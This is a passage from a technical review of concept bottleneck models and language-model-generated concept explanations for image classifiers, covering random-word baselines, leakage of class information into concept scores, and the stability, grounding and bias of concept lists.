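Ereshi Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, repeated the concept induction procedure with an automated pipeline and trained the classifier on different targets. They report results comparable to the earlier ones, so the method doesn't seem to depend on one trained network, which was a reasonable worry about the first study. Two of the three researchers also worked on that study, so an independent replication would still be useful. The ranking against GPT-4 needs a separate replication.

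*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) checks labels with generated pictures instead of image search. It uses a program to generate pictures from the proposed concept, then measures the share that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary test images do. A neuron like 43, which activates for almost everything, would no longer pass with almost any label, because an arbitrary image would have only about a 1% chance of exceeding that threshold. The pictures may still contain more than the concept, since an image generator asked for a crosswalk will probably draw a street around it.

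*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses a language model to label the features of sparse autoencoders trained on vision networks. The model receives captions of image patches, each with the feature's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes an explanation of the feature. A simulator, which can be the same model, then predicts activations from that explanation. Like GPT-4 with its object tags, the model works from text and can miss anything the captions leave out. In one example from bird photographs, a feature had an activation of 5 on a patch of grass and 6 on a patch of cloudy sky. Even a feature from a method designed to separate concepts may therefore have no simple name.

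## Does a classifier built on language-model concepts use their meaning?

The builder of a concept bottleneck model chooses the concept names first, instead of having to find names for neurons. But the classifier receives each concept as a number, whatever its name. If it would do just as well when the score for "striped fur" is replaced with a score for random words such as "foot loud", its accuracy is no evidence that it relies on stripes. Since 2023, several groups have made this kind of comparison, and random words have often done about as well as a language model's concepts.

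### Random words in place of features

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested DCLIP, Menon and Vondrick's method of averaging CLIP's scores for the features that GPT-3 listed for each class. They kept the class name in every text but replaced the features, such as "a round shape" for "waffle", with random words ("foot loud") or characters ("jmhj, !J#m"). They called this version WaffleCLIP and used 30 random texts per class.

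They also scrambled GPT-3's own features in several ways. The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets, including birds, satellite images, food and pets.

| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's features for the class | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| One random set of GPT-3's features, the same for every class | 58.16% |
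| GPT-3's features, with the words shuffled within each class | 57.55% |
| Features drawn at random for each class | 56.82% |
| Five times as many features drawn at random for each class | 58.02% |
| The whole list of another class | 55.03% |

With one version of CLIP, random text gave the same gain as GPT-3's features, but with two others GPT-3's features were ahead by 0.2 and 0.6 points. The gain on ImageNet was about 1 point, smaller than the 3 to 5 points Menon and Vondrick reported, possibly because Roth and colleagues began every text with "A photo of a", the standard wording for CLIP.

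The last row shows that the content of the texts does affect CLIP's predictions. Giving each class another class's list lowered accuracy to below that of the bare class names. But the effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.6% on satellite images, but did not fall at all on the 200 bird species (52.47% with the right lists and 52.52% with the wrong ones). The bird classifier would therefore have been about as accurate if its explanations had listed a different species' features.

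### Why averaging helps whatever the texts say

CLIP's score for a class depends partly on arbitrary details of wording. In this invented example, CLIP scores a photograph of a waffle against two class names with three random endings.

| Ending | "waffle" | "pancake" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| foot loud | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| jmhj, !J#m | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| green seven | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| **Average** | **0.30** | **0.28** |

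With only the first ending, the method would choose "pancake". The average gives the right answer because the endings shift the scores in different directions and every text contains the class name.

The same thing can be written with vectors. If x is the image's vector, t₁ to tₙ are the text vectors, and all have length 1, then

(1/n) · Σ x · tᵢ = x · [(1/n) · Σ tᵢ]

So averaging the scores is the same as comparing the image with the average of the text vectors. This average keeps what the texts share and partly cancels out their differences.

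This also fits the results for features drawn at random. If each class gets its own small draw, some classes will by chance get more helpful texts than others. Drawing five times as many texts, or using the same texts for every class, reduces that unevenness. Roth and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the text vectors, which did not help. This is unsurprising, because the noisy copies of a vector average back to the original, which still reflects any quirks in the text's wording.

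If the features helped because of their meaning, using only the best-matching feature for each class should also work. When Roth and colleagues scored each class by its best-matching feature instead of the average over its features, accuracy over 11 datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the 55.01% achieved with class names alone.

Text from a language model can still help the classifier. GPT-3's features changed more of CLIP's predictions than random text did, and combining the two worked better than random text alone. A broader hint worked better still. Asking GPT-3 what all the classes have in common and adding the answer to the prompt, for example "A photo of a food: a waffle", raised accuracy from 57.34% to 58.96% with a single text per class. This mainly helps with ambiguous names such as "boxer", which could be a dog or an athlete. But the hint's meaning doesn't always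 matter in the expected way, since CLIP recognised bird species slightly better with the hint "land use" than with "bird".

### Taking away the class name

WaffleCLIP leaves open whether descriptions could help if averaging over the class name were impossible. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, therefore used the class name in only one text and left it out of all the others. The class score is essentially

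w · φ(name, x) + average of φ(d, x)

where φ is CLIP's similarity score, d runs over the descriptions and w sets the weight of the name. A random string should contribute nothing in this test, because it no longer brings another copy of the name with it.

They also suspected that a language model often lists true but useless features. Albatrosses and penguins are both seabirds, so "is a seabird" can't separate them, while "sailing through the air" can. Their method selects descriptions like this:

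1. CLIP uses the class names to pick the most likely classes for a photograph, usually three.
2. The program looks up how well each description in a large pool matches labelled training images of those classes.
3. For each class, it keeps the five descriptions that match that class most strongly compared with its rivals.

The table shows accuracy in percent, using the best value of w for each set of descriptions.

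| Descriptions | ImageNet | Birds | Satellite | Scenes | Textures | Flowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (class name only) | 61.9 | 51.7 | 40.9 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 62.8 |
| Language model's, for the right class | 62.0 | 51.8 | 43.3 | 39.9 | 43.1 | 63.0 |
| Language model's, assigned at random | 61.9 | 52.0 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 43.2 | 62.8 |
| Five selected from the language model's | 62.6 | 53.8 | 49.9 | 42.6 | 47.2 | 66.4 |
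| Five selected from a random pool | 62.2 | 52.3 | 40.8 | 40.4 | 44.7 | 66.1 |

Without selection, the language model's descriptions added almost nothing except on satellite images and scenes. Selected descriptions helped on every dataset, though only slightly on ImageNet, where Ma and colleagues suspect that cluttered backgrounds limit the benefit. They conclude that meaning does help if one selects the right descriptions.

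The last row makes that conclusion less general. On flowers, selecting from a random pool gave nearly the whole gain, so most of it must come from using labelled images to select texts, not from the texts' meaning. Satellite images give the best evidence that meaning matters, since random texts did not help there at all. But that collection has no standard training set, and Ma and colleagues selected texts using 1,000 of its images per class, so the size of the gain is reliable only if they excluded those images from the test.

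The selected descriptions also do not always make sense as explanations. For a satellite image of a highway, they included "road markings" and "vehicles", but for a crosshatched texture, they included "stretchy and flexible" and "often surrounded by loose debris".

Ma and colleagues also set w to zero, so that only the descriptions counted. With the language model's own assignments, the classifier then correctly identified 3.5% of the birds (guessing would give 0.5%) and 28.1% of the satellite images. With the selected descriptions, it identified 41.5% of the birds, but the method had already used the class names to narrow 200 species to three.

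### Training makes the names matter even less

DCLIP has no trained weights. Most bottleneck models do, and training can extract information from scores whose names mean nothing.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain one reason. In the label-free model and several others, the concept scores are a linear function of the image's vector f(x), and the class scores are a linear function of the concept scores. The two steps multiply into one:

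W₂ · (W₁ · f(x)) = (W₂ · W₁) · f(x) = W · f(x)

W₁ holds the weights that produce the concept scores, and W₂ holds those that produce the class scores. With enough concepts, training can find a W₂ that makes the product of the two, W, almost any matrix, whatever the concepts are. The model then classifies as if it had no concept layer. Tapli and colleagues trained one such model on 100 ImageNet classes with random strings as concepts, and another with terms from Roman law. Both reached more than 85% accuracy.

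*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines models that add a concept layer to a network after training. It used random directions in the network's activations as "concepts". A layer with only a few concepts restricts the classifier, but accuracy approached that of an unrestricted classifier as the number of random directions grew. Real concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random directions. This probably explains why LaBo, with up to 50,000 concepts, reached similar accuracy with almost any source of text.

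Accuracy therefore can't help anyone choose between two explanations. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 write a second list of concepts for ImageNet. Accuracy hardly changed (71.89%, against an average of 71.95% with the first list), but the concepts and weights behind individual predictions could be quite different.

In their CBM-Suite, Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to the calculation of the concept scores, so that the two layers no longer merge into one. They report that accuracy then depends on whether the concepts are relevant. But this does not guarantee that each score contains only information about the concept it is named after.

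### How "striped fur" can carry the class

Researchers use "leakage" to mean that a concept score contains information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose a classifier has to separate tigers from zebras using only a score for "striped fur". Both animals have stripes, so the concept can't separate them. The classifier computes 10 × score − 8 and answers "tiger" if the result is positive.

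| Photograph | Stripes? | Concept score | Result | Label | Label if the score is rounded to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiger A | yes | 0.92 | 1.2 | tiger | tiger |
| Tiger B | yes | 0.88 | 0.8 | tiger | tiger |
| Zebra A | yes | 0.72 | −0.8 | zebra | tiger |
| Zebra B | yes | 0.68 | −1.2 | zebra | tiger |

Every score is above 0.5, so the model detects stripes correctly each time. It also labels every animal correctly, but it can't be using the presence of stripes to tell them apart, since they all have stripes. It uses the size of the score instead, which differs between animals perhaps because CLIP associates the phrase "striped fur" more with tigers. So the explanation "tiger, because of striped fur" is wrong, even though it looks reasonable.

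Leakage also means that correcting a concept's score can make the classifier's prediction worse. A person who sees obvious stripes on Zebra A might raise its stripes score from 0.72 to 1, which would change the label from "zebra" to "tiger". Similarly, in the robot experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues, perfect corrections to a language model's concepts made the classifier less accurate.

Leakage sometimes starts in the training labels. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* attributes some of the leakage in VLG-CBM to linking concepts to classes before labelling the images. If the language model lists "striped fur" only for tigers, the detector looks for it only in photographs of tigers. No zebra can then get that label, so "striped fur" effectively means "tiger".

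### What expert labels reveal

Checking concept scores against the truth requires images that people have already labelled. Debole and colleagues used three such collections: computer-generated shapes with 42 concepts, where the task was to detect a red pill-shaped object; celebrity faces with 39, where it was to predict gender; and birds with 112, where it was to identify the species. Every model used the experts' list of concepts, so the study tested how well foundation models label concepts, not how well language models choose them.

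The labels agreed best on birds, where Grounding DINO, an object detector, had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%, while CLIP had 53% and 58%. On faces, a small version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, did best, with 69% and 67%. On the shapes, CLIP had 32% and 30%, and LLaVA had 13% on both. Concepts there are as simple as "red wall", so Debole and colleagues suspect that the pictures' artificial look lowered the scores. These models were small by 2026 standards, and newer ones may well label images better.

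They then trained bottleneck models on the labels. In the table, the class F1 score measures the final predictions. Concept AUC measures how well the scores separate images with a concept from images without it.

| Source of concept labels (model) | Shapes: class F1 | Shapes: concept AUC | Shapes: leakage | Faces: class F1 | Faces: concept AUC | Faces: leakage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
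| Experts (ordinary bottleneck) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| LLaVA (simple baseline) | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| CLIP (LaBo) | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| CLIP (label-free) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

All the models predicted gender very well, including those that were bad at recognising facial features. On the shapes, the label-free model nearly matched the expert-trained one despite having far worse concept scores. The AUC figures are only useful for comparing models, because guessing normally gives 0.5 and values such as 0.17 are hard to take literally.

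To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues ranked the concepts from least to most related to the class. They trained a simple classifier on the least related concept, then on the two least related, and so on, once with the experts' labels and once with the model's scores. If the model's scores for supposedly irrelevant concepts predict the class better than the experts' labels do, the scores must contain extra information about the class. The leakage score averages these advantages on a scale from 0 to 1.

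A model can leak even if its concepts are accurate, like the tiger classifier above, and it can have useless concepts without leaking, because random scores carry no information about the class. VLG-CBM seems close to the second case on the shapes, where its predictions were almost random. The LLaVA baseline had the best concept AUC on faces among the models without expert labels, but also the worst leakage. One possible cause of the leakage is that the prompt gave the class of each training image before asking about its concepts, so the answers may partly reflect LLaVA's associations with men and women.

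In Debole and colleagues' results, models with higher concept AUC mixed different concepts together less and had fewer correlations between concepts that were absent from the real labels. Their summary that concept accuracy and quality are not strongly correlated therefore holds for leakage, but not for these two measures of quality.

The leakage measure can also miss problems. On birds, the label-free model identified species almost as well as the expert-trained one, even though its concept AUC was 0.25 against 0.91. Its leakage was only 0.01, because the 112 expert labels already contain enough information to identify the species, so the model's scores can hardly predict species better than the labels do.

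### A penalty for extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the usual training method allows leakage because it requires each score to contain enough information to recover its concept but doesn't prevent the score from containing more. In principle, one score could encode the entire photograph and still meet the requirement.

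Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty. For each training image x with class y and concept labels cⱼ, training maximises

log q(y | z) + β · Σ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) − γ · Σ D(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ))

Here zⱼ is the raw score for concept j, and z is all the scores together. The first term rewards the right class, and the second rewards scores from which the concepts can be recovered. In the third, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the score's distribution given the image with its distribution given only the concept label. If the two are identical, the image adds no information about the score beyond what the label provides. The constants β and γ weight the last two terms.

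With the distributions that Almudévar and colleagues chose, the penalty for a yes-or-no concept is half the squared distance between the image's average score and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Suppose the average score for "striped fur" is 5 for each tiger image and 1 for each zebra image. Both animals have stripes, so the target is 3 for both, and the penalty for each image is 2² / 2 = 2. Moving both scores to 3 removes the penalty and the difference that distinguished tigers from zebras. The model also adds random noise to its scores, which makes any small remaining differences harder to detect.

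They tested this by leaving some known properties of the images out of the concept list. Leakage here is how much the scores reveal about the omitted properties beyond what the listed concepts reveal, measured as a share of the uncertainty about those properties. The "strict" rows use the highest value of γ.

| | MPI3D (objects) | Shapes3D (objects) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Birds | Animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
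| Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Leakage, strict | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Class accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | 99.9% | 100.0% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Class accuracy, strict | 24.9% | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

The first two columns show that accuracy can be misleading. The task was to identify an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape, yet the ordinary bottleneck model got almost every answer right. Adding the penalty removed most of that accuracy. The models still recognised the concepts themselves about as well, with a drop of at most half a point on the three datasets where recognition was not already perfect.

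Only the CIFAR-10 test used concepts from a language model (64 attributes from GPT-3), and the penalty barely reduced leakage there. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information remains difficult on varied images. Their measure can also miss leakage. With a low γ on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5%, yet the model still identified every shape, so its scores must have contained shape information that the measure did not cover.

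The penalty also needs a label for every concept, which is a problem for language-model concepts. If CLIP or LLaVA supplies the labels, the penalty pulls the scores towards those labels, including the wrong ones. And if the labels mark "striped fur" only on tigers, the penalty won't remove the class information from that concept's score, because the label itself contains it.

Researchers have tried other remedies. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains a model to detect concepts accurately and limit leakage at the same time. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes several designs that give the extra information a separate, unnamed channel. This may keep more of it out of the named concepts' scores, but it leaves part of each prediction unexplained.

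### Checks that would establish more

If a classifier is highly accurate with a readable list of concepts, the concept scores together contain enough information to predict the class. But an individual score may not measure the concept it is named after, and the classifier might do no worse with different names.

The easiest further check is to train the same model with the same number of random words. Tapli and colleagues want comparisons between relevant and irrelevant concepts to become standard, and *Concept Flow Models* (2026) already includes random phrases as a baseline. If the real concepts do no better, their meaning isn't needed for the accuracy. If they do better, the wording of at least some concepts matters, though not necessarily the ones an explanation shows. Another useful check is to swap lists between classes, which Roth and colleagues did to find that the features of individual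 bird species made no difference. Both checks are more informative with few concepts, because large numbers of random ones can reproduce almost any classifier.

An analyst can test whether each score follows its concept by comparing the scores with expert labels on a sample of images. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal the problem with the tigers and zebras, so the analyst also has to check whether scores differ between images that share a concept label but belong to different classes.

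Changing the scores shows how the classifier uses them. A simple test is to round every score to yes or no, as Skirzyński and colleagues did, and measure how far accuracy drops. Another is to correct wrong scores, which should improve the predictions. Almudévar and colleagues found, however, that correcting many concepts in ordinary bottleneck models could increase the error. Part of the difficulty is choosing the new value, since a raw score has no natural maximum. The usual choice for "present" is a value near the top of the range seen in training, which in the example would again make the classifier label a zebra as a tiger.

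None of these changes to the scores tests whether the "striped fur" score itself responds to stripes. Testing that would require editing the photograph, for instance by painting over a tiger's stripes, and checking whether the score falls.

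## What are the risks of explanations written by language models?

Painting over a tiger's stripes in a picture can reveal that a classifier's "striped fur" score doesn't depend on stripes. Other problems arise earlier, when a language model writes the list of concepts. The list may include things that aren't in the pictures, sound more convincing than it should, change from one run to the next, or leave out what a specialist would look for.

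### Filler and ungrounded concepts

A language model asked for a fixed number of concepts will usually return that number, even if the class has fewer distinctive features. Barua and colleagues required seven concepts in their prompt, and they suspect this is partly why GPT-4 listed "public transport" for a beauty salon.

Other prompts ask for many more concepts. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini write exactly 25 visual concepts of two or three words for each ImageNet class. The prompt bans the class name and its synonyms. Later prompts also ban every concept already accepted or rejected, which prevents repetition but leaves fewer obvious features to name each time.

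Some of the concepts that LaBo takes from GPT-3's sentences are false. In Yang and colleagues' examples, one of the three most heavily weighted concepts for the Barbeton daisy is "scientific name for the flower is taraxacum officinal", which misspells the scientific name of the common dandelion.

Filtering removes many unsuitable concepts. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) report that filtering cut the average number of concepts per class from 26.42 to 17.49. The removed third were not necessarily all false, because filters typically remove duplicates too. Some unsuitable concepts also remain after filtering. Debole and colleagues found "a Mohs hardness of 10" (a measure of how hard a mineral is to scratch) and "loud, rasping voice" in concept lists that had already been filtered.

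Checking concepts against images should catch more of these errors, but CLIP, the usual tool for this, is unreliable. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP's scores depend on a concept being visible. They compared images of a class that show a concept, such as a bird's tail, with images of the same class that don't show it and images of another class that never has it.

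| Images | Concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class, no concept | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often a group of images without the concept scored higher than a group with it. Guessing would give 50%, so CLIP did no better than chance on birds. Its average score clearly fell only when the class changed. CLIP will probably score "tail" about as highly when a bird's tail is hidden behind a branch as when it is visible.

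Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a remedy called CHILI. CLIP divides an image into patches, and its score for image I and text T is a sum of contributions:

S(I, T) = Σ A(i, l, h) + ε

Here A(i, l, h) is what patch i contributes through attention head h in layer l, and ε is a remainder. Attention heads are the parts of the network that combine information from different patches. CHILI splits each head's contributions into a part from the object and a part from its surroundings, and keeps only the object's part. Kazmierczak and colleagues report that CHILI beats competing methods at locating concepts and at detecting them in misleading settings, and that using it in bottleneck models causes a limited loss of accuracy. CHILI improves the scores, but someone still has to remove bad concepts from the list.

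People can screen proposed concepts by hand. For *ConceptTree* (2026), a method for making a robot's choice of actions easier to follow, researchers reviewed a language model's proposals before training and removed concepts that were ambiguous, irrelevant, duplicated or not visible to the camera. All the concept-based models in their comparison used the same reviewed list, so the experiment didn't measure how much the review helped. Barua and colleagues suggest asking for fewer concepts, which is even simpler, but they did not test it.

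### Explanations that read too well

A person who can't inspect a classifier's computation may judge an explanation of it by how clearly the explanation is written. This is a poor guide, because language models can write clearly even when the content is weak.

In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to classify photographs and explain their answers. Each model saw one or five labelled examples of two to four classes, then a new photograph. The explanation was a short text, a list of visible features, a set of if–then rules, or statements in description logic. Another language model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, scored the explanations from 1 to 5.

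| What the judge scored | Short text | Feature list | If–then rules | Description logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to understand | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.92 | 3.97 |
| Logically coherent | 4.84 | 4.89 | 4.72 | 2.97 |
| Every claim visible in the image | 4.46 | 4.81 | 4.77 | 4.40 |
| Mentions everything important in the image | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.70 | 2.31 |
| Separates the class from the alternatives | 3.69 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 3.10 |

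The short texts and feature lists scored almost perfectly for readability and coherence, but much lower for covering the image and separating the classes. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also saw models name the right flower species but give the wrong number of petals. A reader who knows the species is correct has little reason to check the petal count.

Three researchers scored a sample of 192 trials, and their scores correlated fairly well with the judge's (above 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement) on six of the nine measures. The judge's scores are therefore reasonable evidence about the explanations, but they don't measure whether anyone trusted the explanations.

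In the short texts, more coherent explanations were somewhat more likely to accompany correct labels (a correlation of 0.36). This may not be a good reason for readers to trust coherent explanations. The judge saw the photograph and the possible classes, so it could often have recognised a wrong label and marked down the argument for it, but someone who needs help to identify the flower can't do that.

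Research on free text may overstate how much false content a concept list would contain. The feature lists contained fewer unsupported claims than the short texts, probably because a few noun phrases leave less room for error than an argument does. But a bottleneck model attaches a score and a weight to each concept, and these numbers may make a doubtful concept look precise.

The models in this study were also explaining their own answers. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models often gave answers that did not depend on their written reasoning, or gave plausible but misleading reasons. GPT-4 had even less information when it wrote concepts for Barua and colleagues, because it had no access to a classifier.

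*How do I fool you?* provides the clearest evidence of misplaced trust among the human studies, because experts trusted a model whose explanation left out its use of race and gender. A language model did not write that explanation, but one told to list only sensible features could also leave out race and gender. Concepts can also make people more careful, as in Bogani and colleagues' email study, but those concepts came from an annotated dataset. Studies of concepts listed by language models have mostly measured which ones people prefer or find relevant, so they provide little evidence about whether people rely on the classifier too much.

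Public rankings could make the problem worse. Developers can submit their models' explanations to Karadag and colleagues' CBX-Bench. Since its panel of language models can't check faithfulness, a developer could rank higher just by making explanations more convincing.

Better input helps somewhat. When Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues gave the models five examples per class instead of one, accuracy rose by 7 percentage points, and the score for separating the classes rose by 0.26. To find out whether an explanation causes misplaced trust, researchers need to show it to people alongside wrong predictions and record how often people accept those predictions.

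### One opaque model explaining another

If GPT-4 explains a neural network, the user has two systems that are hard to inspect. Dalal and colleagues argue that the method of explanation should itself be open to inspection, especially where safety matters. They present this as an advantage of ECII, because an analyst can trace its labels back to their premises. By contrast, Barua and colleagues could only guess why GPT-4 proposed the concept "public transport".

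Even when a model names something that is in a picture, it may not have relied on the right part of it. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) tested this in *VIGOR* on 1,000 images with marked regions for concepts ranging from colours to actions. For each concept, they compared a map of the model's visual evidence with the marked region. The best model pointed to the right region 38.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for random pointing. For textures, materials and shapes, the best result was 23.9%.

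Larger models were not much better. A model with 2 billion parameters reached 36.5%, and the best model, from the same family, has 38 billion. Chen and colleagues tested nothing larger, so the results may not apply to the leading systems of 2026. The maps also only approximate what a model uses, and human raters disagreed with about 13% of the sampled annotations. Still, the gap is large enough that a correctly named concept is weak evidence of where the model found it.

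One reply to Dalal and colleagues is that people can check an explanation without knowing how a program produced it. Anyone can look for a bread shelf in a photograph, and an analyst can run new pictures of bread shelves through the network. ECII's labels need the same tests, since its label "fire hydrant" failed on new pictures.

This reply is convincing when someone actually runs the tests. Tracing the reasoning is still useful for finding out why a concept failed, or when suitable test images are hard to get.

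In her research summary, Barua proposes combining the two approaches. She plans to fine-tune an open language model to write descriptions in description logic, which a reasoner could then verify. Given the facts in the knowledge base, the reasoner could confirm that a description fits the positive examples and excludes the negative ones, but not that the classifier uses the description.

The results of Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest the fine-tuning would be necessary. Their models had no special training in description logic, and their explanations in that format scored only 2.97 for coherence. Average classification accuracy also fell, from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with description logic. Most of that drop came from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average for the other three fell by less than one percentage point.

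### Lists that change

A language model may propose different concepts each time it receives the same prompt. Researchers often measure this variation with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. For example, two lists of seven concepts with five in common contain nine distinct concepts, so their similarity is 5/9, or about 0.56.

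Shi and colleagues generated concept sets for CIFAR-100 five times and found an average semantic similarity of 0.48 between them. This measure presumably counts concepts with nearly the same meaning as matches. If two sets are the same size, a similarity of 0.48 means that about 35% of the concepts in one have no match in the other.

Explanations can change while accuracy stays the same, as happened with Oikarinen and colleagues' second list for ImageNet. A user comparing two such explanations might think the classifier's behaviour has changed more than it has.

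Switching to another language model can also change the output. *LoCo* (2026) had four language models build graphs of which image labels are compatible with each other. The average Jaccard similarity between the models' graphs ranged from 36% to 70%, depending on the dataset. The overlap was 80% to 94%, measured as the number of shared items divided by the size of the smaller set.

Jaccard similarity and overlap differ when one set is longer than the other. For example, if one model lists 10 items, another lists 20, and they share nine, the Jaccard similarity is 43% and the overlap is 90%. The models in *LoCo* therefore agreed on many of the core items but differed in how many others they added. If concept lists behave the same way, the concepts at the end of a long list are the least reliable, which is another reason not to require a fixed number of concepts.

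A model can also give consistent answers to one prompt and very different answers to a slightly different one. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested three language models on selecting genes from experimental data. When the wording of the request changed, the overlap between the old and new selections was 1.00 for one model, 0.85 for another and 0.15 for the third. In a separate task, all three models gave the same selection on every run, but their overlap with the genes chosen by a standard statistical program was 0.25, 1.00 and 0.00. Setting the temperature to zero may make a concept list more repeatable, but it won't correct a list that is consistently wrong.

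The importance of each concept can also vary when the analysis is repeated on the same images. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), which audits concept-based explanations of medical images, found that consistency depended on the concept and the dataset, both for a vision-language model and for MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images. MedSAM's most consistent concepts varied less than the vision-language model's in several tests, but no concept was the most consistent on every dataset.

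One remedy is to keep only the output that several runs or models agree on. *LoCo* reports such a consensus among four language models, with 22 to 286 pairs of labels depending on the dataset. This should remove one-off mistakes, but errors that the models share will remain. For a bottleneck model, it also helps to save the list of concepts before training, as *ConceptTree* does, so that the list doesn't change when the language model is updated. Explanations that a language model writes afresh for each request don't have this protection.

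### Gaps and bias in specialised fields

General-purpose models and word lists often lack the concepts that specialists use. Dalal and colleagues criticise methods that choose from common English words, which they consider too coarse for gene studies or medical diagnosis. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-3's knowledge of flower species was largely non-visual, and suggest using specialised language models in specialist fields.

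The skin-lesion concepts in Yang and colleagues' examples have a different weakness. The table paraphrases the three most heavily weighted concepts for each of four classes:

| Class | Top three concepts |
| --- | --- |
| Melanoma | dark brown or black; big and dark; skin-coloured, brown or black |
| Moles (melanocytic nevi) | tan; dark brown or black; small and round, a little raised |
| Benign lesions | anywhere from light brown to black; rough or scaly; of a darker shade, for example brown or black |
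| Dermatofibroma | usually painless; red, brown or purple; surrounded by a thin white halo |

Almost all of these describe something visible, but many don't help tell the classes apart. "Dark brown or black" is a top concept for both melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and moles, which are usually harmless. The three melanoma concepts don't include an asymmetric shape or an irregular border, two of the signs doctors look for.

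The crowd workers who rated LaBo's concepts could judge whether a lesion looks brown, but not whether its colour helps to diagnose melanoma. Their ratings therefore can't replace an assessment by dermatologists, who might reject a concept that fits every photograph.

Concepts about people can contain stereotypes. GPT-3, for example, described weddings in terms of a groom in a tuxedo. CLIP may fail to filter these stereotypes out. Kazmierczak and colleagues cite studies that found gender and racial biases in CLIP, and their own experiment suggests that CLIP's scores depend heavily on context. Debole and colleagues describe a model that wrongly detects a necktie and uses it to classify a face as male. The explanation "male, because of the necktie" sounds reasonable to people who associate neckties with men, so they may not check whether there is a tie.

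A list of sensible concepts can also hide a bad reason for a prediction. Chen and colleagues describe how a model might correctly report pneumonia on a chest X-ray while relying on marks left by the imaging process. A language model asked for signs of pneumonia would list medical signs and probably not those marks. If information about the marks then leaks into the score for a medical sign, the explanation will look clinically sound even though the prediction relies on the marks.

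*ConceptSMILE* tests for part of this problem by checking whether the importance of each concept changes when an image contains artefacts unrelated to the disease. Human review can also help. Stammer and colleagues recommend it even for concepts that a program has named carefully, because a well-named concept may still track a spurious feature. In medicine, reviewers should also write down the signs they expect before they see the list. If they only approve the listed concepts one by one, they could easily miss that "irregular border" is absent from the melanoma list.
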